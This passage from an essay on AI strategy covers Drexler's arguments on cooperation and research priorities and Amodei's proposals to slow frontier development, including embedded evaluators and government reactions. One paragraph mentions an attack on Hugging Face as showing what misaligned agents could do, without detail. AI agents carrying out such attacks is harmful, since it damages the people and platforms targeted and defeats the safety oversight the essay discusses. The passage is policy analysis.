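A state that valued resources in proportion to their amount would race at anything above 56%. The argument therefore works well for a state that mainly wants prosperity, but less well for one that fears what a richer rival could do to it, since security depends on relative strength. Drexler accepts this, and says cooperation would also require reliable defences and ways to verify that nobody is preparing an attack.

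### Negotiated restraint

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use this lead to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Mateusz objected that China was not far behind and would probably overcome its dependence on foreign chips, so the coalition would have little time to secure its position.

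In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for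 legislation.

The other two steps are harder. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he also recognises that it would be hard to verify authoritarian states' compliance. Embedded evaluators could help if both sides accepted them, but a state would have to let foreigners or a trusted third party into its most sensitive laboratories.

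Governments have reacted less warmly than companies to the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. The criticism has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

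That condition limits how long the allies could slow down alone. If a developer four months ahead halves its pace and its rival doesn't slow down, the lead will be gone in eight months, and the developer will have gained only four months for safety work. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this to be a serious risk. A rival that depends on copying the leader would also slow down, because it would have less to copy. But the year or two that Amodei hopes for would probably require a much larger lead or China's agreement.

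Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the call to slow down but expected research to continue while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a company. It could also make rival states more suspicious, because they would see even less of what the leader had.

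### What to build first

Countries and companies also choose what kind of lead to pursue. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler argues that this choice will become the main strategic question as AI makes development cheaper. Research leaders now spend much of their effort deciding which projects are feasible when experts are scarce and development cycles take months. If automated research can finish a difficult project in weeks, the choice of projects depends less on feasibility and more on the value of the result.

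The order of inventions can then change the outcome. A tool for understanding what AI systems are doing is more useful if it arrives before those systems act without supervision, as is a defence against cyberattacks if it arrives before a new kind of attack. Drexler advises researchers to work on important problems even if they are hard, because "the hardness is temporary but the importance isn't". He also thinks they should start early, since the teams already working on a problem will be the first to notice when it becomes solvable.

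This gives a leader an alternative to using its lead to dominate. It could spend several months of automated research on secure software and share the results with its rivals, which would protect them without helping them attack. But a company under commercial pressure might not want to use its lead this way, and Drexler notes that research careers reward visible progress on established measures. One developer's good choice also doesn't stop another from using equally cheap research to build weapons.

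Automation will also help more with some problems than others, because it works best when a program can score the result. Some defensive work allows this, such as writing software with proofs that a computer can check. It is much harder to score whether an AI system is trustworthy or whether two rival states will accept a security agreement. Unless researchers find better ways to evaluate such work, automation will most advance whatever is easiest to measure, even when people agree that something else should come first.
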